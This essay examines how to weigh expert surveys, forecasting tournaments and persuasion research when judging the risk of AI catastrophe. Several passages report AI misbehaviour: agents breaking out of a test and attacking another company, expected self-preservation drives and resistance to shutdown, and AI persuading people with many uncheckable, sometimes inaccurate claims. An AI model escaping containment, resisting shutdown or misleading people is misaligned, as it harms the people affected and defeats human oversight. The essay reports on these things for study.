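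A specialist checking a claim in her own field knows which journals and colleagues to consult, so a result about ordinary readers and recent news stories may not apply to her. Searching can still mislead her if most of the people who kept writing about the subject are believers, as Sempere suspects is true of AI risk. Searching for the technical terms in Ruth's argument will mainly turn up people who accept it, so she should also search for the names sceptics give their position.

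### What the Dunning–Kruger finding shows

People often dismiss a confident dissenter by citing the Dunning–Kruger effect, usually taken to mean that incompetent people are too incompetent to realise it. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with other students. On average, those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Students in the top quarter tended to place themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one.

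Much of this pattern would appear even if weak students were no worse at judging themselves than strong ones. Suppose no students have any idea how they did, and all place themselves at the 62nd percentile because most people think they are a little above average. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is about the 12th percentile, will overestimate themselves by 50 points. The top quarter, at about the 88th, will underestimate themselves by 26, and the graph will look much like the famous one.

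Luck adds to the effect. Some students are in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so their high opinion of themselves may be partly right. If scores on two similar tests have a correlation of 0.5, students in the bottom quarter on the first will average about the 32nd percentile on the second. A researcher who uses only the first test will overstate how badly these students misjudge their ability.

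Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tried to remove these distortions in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*. They compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their scores on an intelligence test. If less intelligent people were especially poor judges of their own intelligence, their estimates should have scattered more widely around the trend, and the trend should have bent at the lower end. Gignac and Zajenkowski found little sign of either.

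Some of the original claim may survive. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic tests with thousands of people and compared several mathematical models of how they judged themselves. In the models that fitted best, low scorers were worse at telling whether their individual answers were right. The statistical criticism also doesn't show that people know how good they are. In the example with identical guesses, the bottom quarter still misjudge themselves by 50 points. So neither Ruth nor a sceptic can infer from her confidence whether she is competent.

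### Finding a minority that is right

Surveys usually treat the most popular answer as the group's answer, which fails when only a few people know the truth. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a method for such cases in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. The method has four steps.

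1. Ask each person for an answer, yes or no.
2. Ask each person to predict what percentage of the others will say yes.
3. Average the predictions.
4. Choose the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 60% say yes and predict, on average, that 84% will say yes. The other 40% say no, but they know that Philadelphia is an easy mistake to make and predict that 72% will say yes. The average prediction across both groups is then about 79% for yes and 21% for no. Since 40% said no, more than the 21% predicted, "no" is the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct.

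To see why this works, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 60% would if it were not. Nobody is certain whether it is, so every prediction, and therefore the average, falls between 60% and 90%. The actual share who say yes is 60% if the true answer is no, which is below the average prediction, and 90% if the true answer is yes, which is above it. In the second case the method agrees with the majority, so it doesn't favour minorities as such.

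Prelec and colleagues tested the "surprisingly popular" method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks, and photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged to be benign or malignant. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Forecasting is harder, since nobody knows the answer yet. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick and colleagues (2020) tested the method on American football games, basketball games and the 2018 midterm elections. It did slightly better than other ways of combining opinions when they applied it to people who had shown they knew the subject.

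The proof assumes that people answer honestly and share a roughly correct idea of how many would give each answer if that answer were true, and how many would if it were false. People have some idea of how often others mistake a big city for a capital, but nobody knows how many AI researchers would be alarmed if the danger were real, or how many would be if it were not.

The predictions can also be wrong for social reasons. Suppose 20% of researchers think a catastrophe is likely, but most of them keep quiet for fear of ridicule, so the average prediction is that only 10% think so. "Likely" will then be surprisingly popular whether or not it is true. If the alarmed researchers are instead constantly in the news, the average prediction may be 30%, and the method will pick "unlikely". Ruth would learn only which side speaks up more. Even if the predictions were accurate, the method would give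 her a yes or a no, when she needs a probability.

### When a persuasive argument comes from a machine

How much a convincing argument should move Ruth depends on how often false arguments convince her too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives her a new reason to worry about this. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a human or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

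The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
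|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

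AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

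People in the study were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Those who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to say their partner had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If this holds for Ruth, an argument full of claims she can't check will seem stronger to her than it is.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether AI is equally persuasive when arguing for true and false conclusions, because a policy proposal isn't simply true or false. But they cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which it talked people into them. Being convinced by a persuader that can do both is weaker evidence that a claim is true, because the persuader's success depends less on whether the claim is true. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers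 talking to strangers by text, and people may respond differently to a friend or in a spoken conversation.

Most of the effect also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the change produced by AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the change produced by humans fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Ruth could therefore write down her estimate after a persuasive conversation and reconsider the question some months later. If her estimate has fallen, she may have escaped the persuader's influence or merely forgotten some good reasons. She should therefore keep a list of the claims that moved her, so that she can check them one at a time.

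## Surveys of AI experts and the difficulty of finding a consensus

Ruth's view is contrarian only if most of the relevant experts reject it, so she needs to know who they are and what they think. Luke Muehlhauser faced the same problem in *Is my view contrarian?* He expected the long-run effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work people can) to be extremely bad. A poll of the hundred most cited authors in AI suggested that his view differed somewhat from theirs. But he thought that such people knew a lot about current methods, especially in their own subfield, and usually hadn't read or thought much about AI's long-run effects on the world.

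Muehlhauser could instead ask people who specialise in the effects of AGI, but there is no credential for that specialty. These specialists know the arguments, as he does, but he knows of no evidence that they predict events better than others. They are also a self-selected group, a problem Sempere later raised about people who study AI risk. One of Muehlhauser's readers concluded that Muehlhauser shouldn't set aside the many AI researchers who don't specialise in the subject. When no group is obviously trustworthy, Muehlhauser stops trying to settle whether he is a contrarian and remains quite uncertain.

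Polls of people who seem equally qualified can give different results. At a 2011 conference on the foundations of quantum physics, nobody polled thought a useful quantum computer was 50 to 100 years away. At another conference on the same subject two years later, 21% thought so.

On AI, the differences between groups are larger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI gave an average probability of 50.5% to extinction or a similar loss of human power. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. Ruth's 60% would not have stood out in the Harvard audience. Two samples of professionals can also disagree on a milder question. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, against 56%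 of the experts in a Pew Research Center survey.

A survey's results depend partly on who is sampled. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine reported working at a company building the most advanced systems. This is a sensible panel for ranking risks, but it can't show whether people who don't specialise in AI risk think the risks are serious.

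### What the unconcerned experts know

Ruth has been assuming that her sceptics know the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether AI experts do. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. He also invited about a hundred doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. Respondents rated their knowledge of eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average agreement with four of the statements.

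| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers have firm opinions, while the other two groups average close to 3, the neutral point, on the first three statements. A majority of every group, or close to it, agreed with the fourth statement, so someone who thinks the risks are overstated may still want researchers to worry about them.

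Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In one, people see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that we can switch off, and they think talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. In the other, they see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters are correlations between answers, some fairly weak, so many respondents probably hold a mixture of the two views.

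The least concerned people were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. One of these terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself and gain power, which is close to Ruth's fourth step. Field's abstract says 21% "had heard of" it, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew it a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and probably more.

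Field thinks that much of the scepticism may come from not knowing the research. Of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. If he is right, Ruth can learn little about whether her argument has a flaw from the low estimates of experts who don't know the research, since they have never examined her argument.

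But the causation could run the other way. People who are already worried read about AI safety and learn its terms, while people who find the idea silly don't. A theologian knows more words for the attributes of God than an atheist does, but few atheists would take this as evidence that they are wrong. Field's results can't separate the two explanations, because he measured knowledge and concern at the same time. He also asked people to read a short text, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. This is slight evidence against the idea that they only lacked information, though five minutes of reading is a weak test.

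The safety group also seems to have had only seven people, since all its averages are multiples of one seventh. Most of them came from a fellowship that people join because they are concerned, so they could account for part of the pattern. If about 26 people knew the term "scalable oversight", the 15% who thought we can always turn AIs off were about four people. The safety group's average of 1.29 is too low for any of its members to have been among those four. If all seven knew the term, about 21% of the others who knew it thought we can always turn AIs off, so the gap shrinks but does not disappear.

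Familiarity with a term is a poor measure of whether somebody has considered the idea. About half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most barely knew the usual name for the argument. The safety researchers knew less than the other respondents about some of the harder ideas in machine learning. Before Ruth treats a sceptic's 1% estimate as evidence against her view, she could ask him to state the fourth step of her argument and say what is wrong with it, and she should expect him to ask her how the systems are trained.

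### What a median of 10% means

The largest regular surveys of AI researchers' views on catastrophe come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led all four rounds and writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, about 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

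Survey respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

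Ruth's 60% is well above what most of these researchers believe, but to the extent that they are the relevant experts, a sceptic below 1% is a contrarian too. The median of 10% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. Ruth's odds of 3 to 2 are 13.5 times higher, and a sceptic at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which are 11 times lower, so the two are about equally far from the median.

But she can't put much weight on the exact figure. If one person in ten answers a survey and half of those give at least 10%, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 5% to 95%. A low response rate doesn't bias the result if people's reasons for answering are unrelated to their opinions, but worried researchers may be keener to answer a survey about the future of AI. The sample also probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its addresses.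 Their views may well differ from academics' views. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found the academics more sceptical that AI would bring about explosive growth.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. The median respondent expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect all occupations to be automatable until 2098. These answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Wording seems to matter less for questions about catastrophe. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the 2023 results, in which between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk above 10%, depending on the version of the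 question. Asked instead how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance.

All these questions suggest the catastrophe to respondents, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to them partly for this reason. Portfolio reports that when another survey let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. Both results can be right, because someone may give extinction a 10% chance and still be more troubled by deepfakes, which are already here.

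People also tend to simplify the result when they repeat it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), describes the median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if we keep building it. But the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and a respondent could have assigned most of the 10% to those futures.

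### Experts who predict one another

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI specialists and superforecasters, called LEAP. The same people answer repeatedly, so changes in its results are less likely to come from a change of sample than changes between one-off surveys are. The experts still differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI about an 81% chance or more of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it about 30% or less.

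Some of the panel's questions have no answer that everyone would accept, such as whether progress by 2030 will have been "rapid". For these, the institute asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would say so. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as an ordinary probability. It corrected the wording after a critic, titotal, objected, as readers discuss under *Introducing LEAP*. The predicted share can differ from the probability because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, will still answer 23%.

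Many of the 2026 results on danger in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* are conditional. The experts give about a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When they don't assume rapid progress, they expect little change in the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. Ruth can't use the 25% figure as an estimate of the risk unless she also knows how likely rapid progress is.

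The panel's explanations may help her more than its numbers. Forecasters disagreed about what Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release would lead to. Those who expected governments to restrict such models early took the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought that governments have less need to act if companies restrain themselves.

### Where the two camps part

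This kind of disagreement seems typical. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI over eight years. The models broke each opinion into premises and labelled each one as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and looked for the basic points on which the two contradicted each other.

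Causal claims made up about 29% of the premises but 40% of these basic disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the disagreements. Present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. Few of the disagreements came from values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks a failure that causes extinction would leave nobody to develop countermeasures.

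Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to say that people design AI and needn't give it any dangerous drives, while pessimists expect it to develop abilities and goals that its makers did not foresee. This closely resembles Field's distinction between tools and agents. The dispute is mainly about the third, fourth and fifth steps of Ruth's argument: whether systems will have the intended goals, what they will do if they don't, and whether anyone will stop them.

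The result describes a selection of podcast guests who had agreed to speak in public, and it gives more weight to those who talk most, since each of their conclusions enters many comparisons. Models also did the sorting, although two human reviewers found almost nothing to object to in the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for Ruth, because she can learn something from experiments about whether systems resist being switched off, whereas no experiment would settle a dispute about values. It is harder to test whether people could recover from a serious failure, because the test would have to risk one.

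### When the majority moves

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with him about the danger (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Others gave numerical estimates, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes some of them. The table lists these estimates beside the AI Impacts median, because estimates that sound alike often concern different events.

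| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents (median) | Extinction or similar loss of power | No deadline | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |

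Hubinger's figure looks like the median, but it is a more alarming claim, since it leaves out disempowerment and covers only ten years.

Employees who resign publicly over AI risk have seen systems that outsiders haven't, which is a reason to listen to them. But employees who aren't worried have no reason to resign in public, so these statements don't show what most of their colleagues think. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading companies, and admits that they are not representative. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

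Other experts are not persuaded. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the predictions are too vague to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus that could wipe out humanity, because one wrong step can ruin the process.

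It is unclear how far the wider field has moved. The AI Impacts median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people near the middle change their answers. These answers also came well before the events of 2026. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and over four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The question and the sample were different, but there is no sign of a sudden, large shift in opinion.

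If expert opinion keeps moving towards alarm, whether this vindicates people who were alarmed earlier depends on why it moved. If researchers changed their minds after watching AI agents break out of a test and attack another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, they were responding to evidence about how such systems behave. If they changed their minds because respected colleagues had, the shift could be an information cascade. Opinion could also shift without anyone changing their mind, if worried people join the field and others leave.

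In any of these cases, the shift may be only weak evidence of danger. Suppose experts had a 90% chance of growing more worried if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it is not, because powerful new machines frighten people either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% should move to about 7%. Anyone who had expected the shift and already allowed for it, as Carlsmith recommends, should move less.

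An early dissenter may also have been right about one claim but not another. If a 10% chance is too large to ignore, about half of the surveyed researchers now agree with those who said early on that the risk was too large to ignore. Those who said catastrophe was the most likely outcome, including Ruth, are still in a minority. To show that they judged the matter better than their critics, they would need predictions about AI that they made before expert opinion shifted and whose outcomes are now known.

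## Forecasting tournaments on AI and extinction

Few people have both made dated forecasts about AI and estimated how likely it is to wipe out humanity. The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did both. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. The institute wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether those who forecast the next few years well would agree about the rest of the century.

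In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers promised questions about three periods: less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. Over four stages, participants recorded their forecasts and reasons, discussed them in teams, and revised them. The organisers could pay for accuracy only on questions that would soon have answers. For the longer-term questions, they paid participants for explanations that persuaded others and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

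The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's report, as presented in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) and on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
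| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

"Extinction" here meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, so the question left out futures in which AI takes permanent control but millions of people survive. The AI Impacts survey counted those futures. Ruth's 60% is for a catastrophe, so the difference in definitions may explain some of the gap between her estimate and these forecasters'. But the experts' 3% is so low that the definitions can hardly explain all of it.

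The expert figure also depends on who took part. Readers of the announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament.

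Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. The two versions also came with different examples, so the cause of the difference is unclear. An employee of the institute thought practised forecasters would be less affected, but the institute hadn't tested this. Ezra Karger, its research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024) that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. The difference between 0.38% and 3% may therefore come partly from differences in how people use small numbers.

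### Four months of argument

Hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants. The two groups agreed fairly well on questions where they could count past events, such as emergency declarations by the World Health Organization, and disagreed most about AI.

Some participants blamed the format. McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and would rather have spent the time on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, as earlier excitement about AI had been, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant wrote that teammates' comments often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning.

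Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering reason for the stalemate: people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no embarrassing result is due for decades. That would make the stalemate less puzzling than it would be among Bayesians, as in Aumann's theorem. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

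This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if the worried participants were reasoning well. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The explanation also applies to the superforecasters, who were just as safe from embarrassment and changed their views just as little.

Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% before he saw the results. He admitted that he couldn't dismiss these experts for his usual reasons, such as bad incentives or a poor grasp of probability. But McCluskey's account made the sceptics' arguments sound like ones he had long thought weak. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, the lowest he could honestly go. This moved him between about a quarter and two fifths of the way to the experts' 3%, which is similar to the weight that people give to advice in psychologists' experiments.

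### Scoring people on how well they know each other's views

The organisers paid participants to predict one another's forecasts because they couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, since feedback is slow and good substitutes for it are hard to find. There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting other participants' forecasts, a skill the institute calls "intersubjective accuracy", also do better on short-run questions.

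In both groups, the people with the highest intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who best predicted others' opinions, gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction. This at first seemed to favour the sceptics. If people who predict opinions well also tend to predict events well, Ruth should give more weight to the lower estimates.

However, people with ordinary opinions have an advantage in such a contest. Suppose most participants put the risk at 1%, and everyone guesses that the others' estimate is halfway between 1% and their own. Ruth, whose own estimate is 60%, predicts 30.5%, while a sceptic at 0.5% predicts 0.75%. The sceptic scores far better, and would even if extinction were certain. Something like this may have happened, since Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

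Familiarity may have helped the superforecasters too, since they belonged to a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together. They were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, but no better at predicting the experts' forecasts. The result still shows that some worried people misjudged how unusual their view was. Ruth can check whether she makes the same mistake by writing down what she expects a survey of researchers to find before she reads it.

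### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

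| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four depended on how fast language models were improving in general, and anyone who misjudged that would probably have got all four wrong. Together, the four ratios are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a single ratio of between two and four. If the results had been independent, the ratios would have multiplied to about 65, which would have been strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

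The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had also expected faster change in AI than the superforecasters did, and there it made their forecasts more accurate.

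Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Few other studies compare generalists with experts. According to the review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the best one found that forecasters and health professionals performed similarly.

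The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, also beat individuals. The median may have done slightly better than predicting no change, but there is no sign that it did better than extending the trend.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Ruth can't use them for extinction, because no trend leads up to it and a rule that nothing will change would have given every unprecedented event a probability of zero.

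### Whether accurate forecasters were less worried

Many people preferred the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% because superforecasters have proven records. The institute could now test that preference by checking whether the participants who did best on the 38 questions tended to give higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

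In this sample, better forecasters didn't give lower numbers, so Ruth can't dismiss the 3% on that ground. The experts came closer on AI, but that doesn't justify preferring their figure either, since people with good overall scores were no more worried than the rest.

But the result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging extinction risk. Each person's score came from just 38 questions, only some of them about AI, so it reflects a good deal of luck and much that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose skill has a true correlation of 0.2 with giving a low estimate of the risk, but accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores. Scores would then have a correlation of just 0.1 with low estimates. Among 169 people, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08, so we couldn't tell such a weak link from none.

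The participants were also similar in ability, as the small gap between the groups suggests. Height matters in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it may be a poor guide to who is better. A comparison that included many poor forecasters might show a link between accuracy and views on risk, but the link could arise merely because poor forecasters answer every question carelessly.

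Forecasters who always expect little to change will score well on questions about slow-moving quantities, even if they couldn't recognise the rare case where something is about to change fast. People who disagree about extinction from AI largely disagree about whether AI is such a case.

More questions will be answered in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%). That result would do little to settle who understands AI better, and either result would depend on one man's opinion.

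Other questions cover employment in rich countries, spending on computer research, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These should show whether AI is changing the world outside the tests. The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over two years forecast well over eight. If they don't, there will be little reason to trust their record on a question about 2100. Success over eight years would give Ruth better evidence of whose judgement lasts, but a method such as Hedge would still lack feedback on catastrophe itself, which it needs most.

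### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and AI as the only subject. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them read, argue and talk by video for eight weeks. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

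The Forecasting Research Institute defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median worried participant gave this a 25% chance by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

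Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The organisers asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-run risk. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes, and the long-run risk after a yes and after a no. In one illustration, a worried person who puts the risk at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% after a yes and raise it to 29.7% after a no. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 25%, as they must if her present estimate is consistent.

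For at least half of each group, the best question was worth at least 5% to 10% as much as an oracle's answer on whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The illustration describes a question of about that value. The institute had no earlier results to compare this with, because it knew of no earlier project that had measured AI questions this way.

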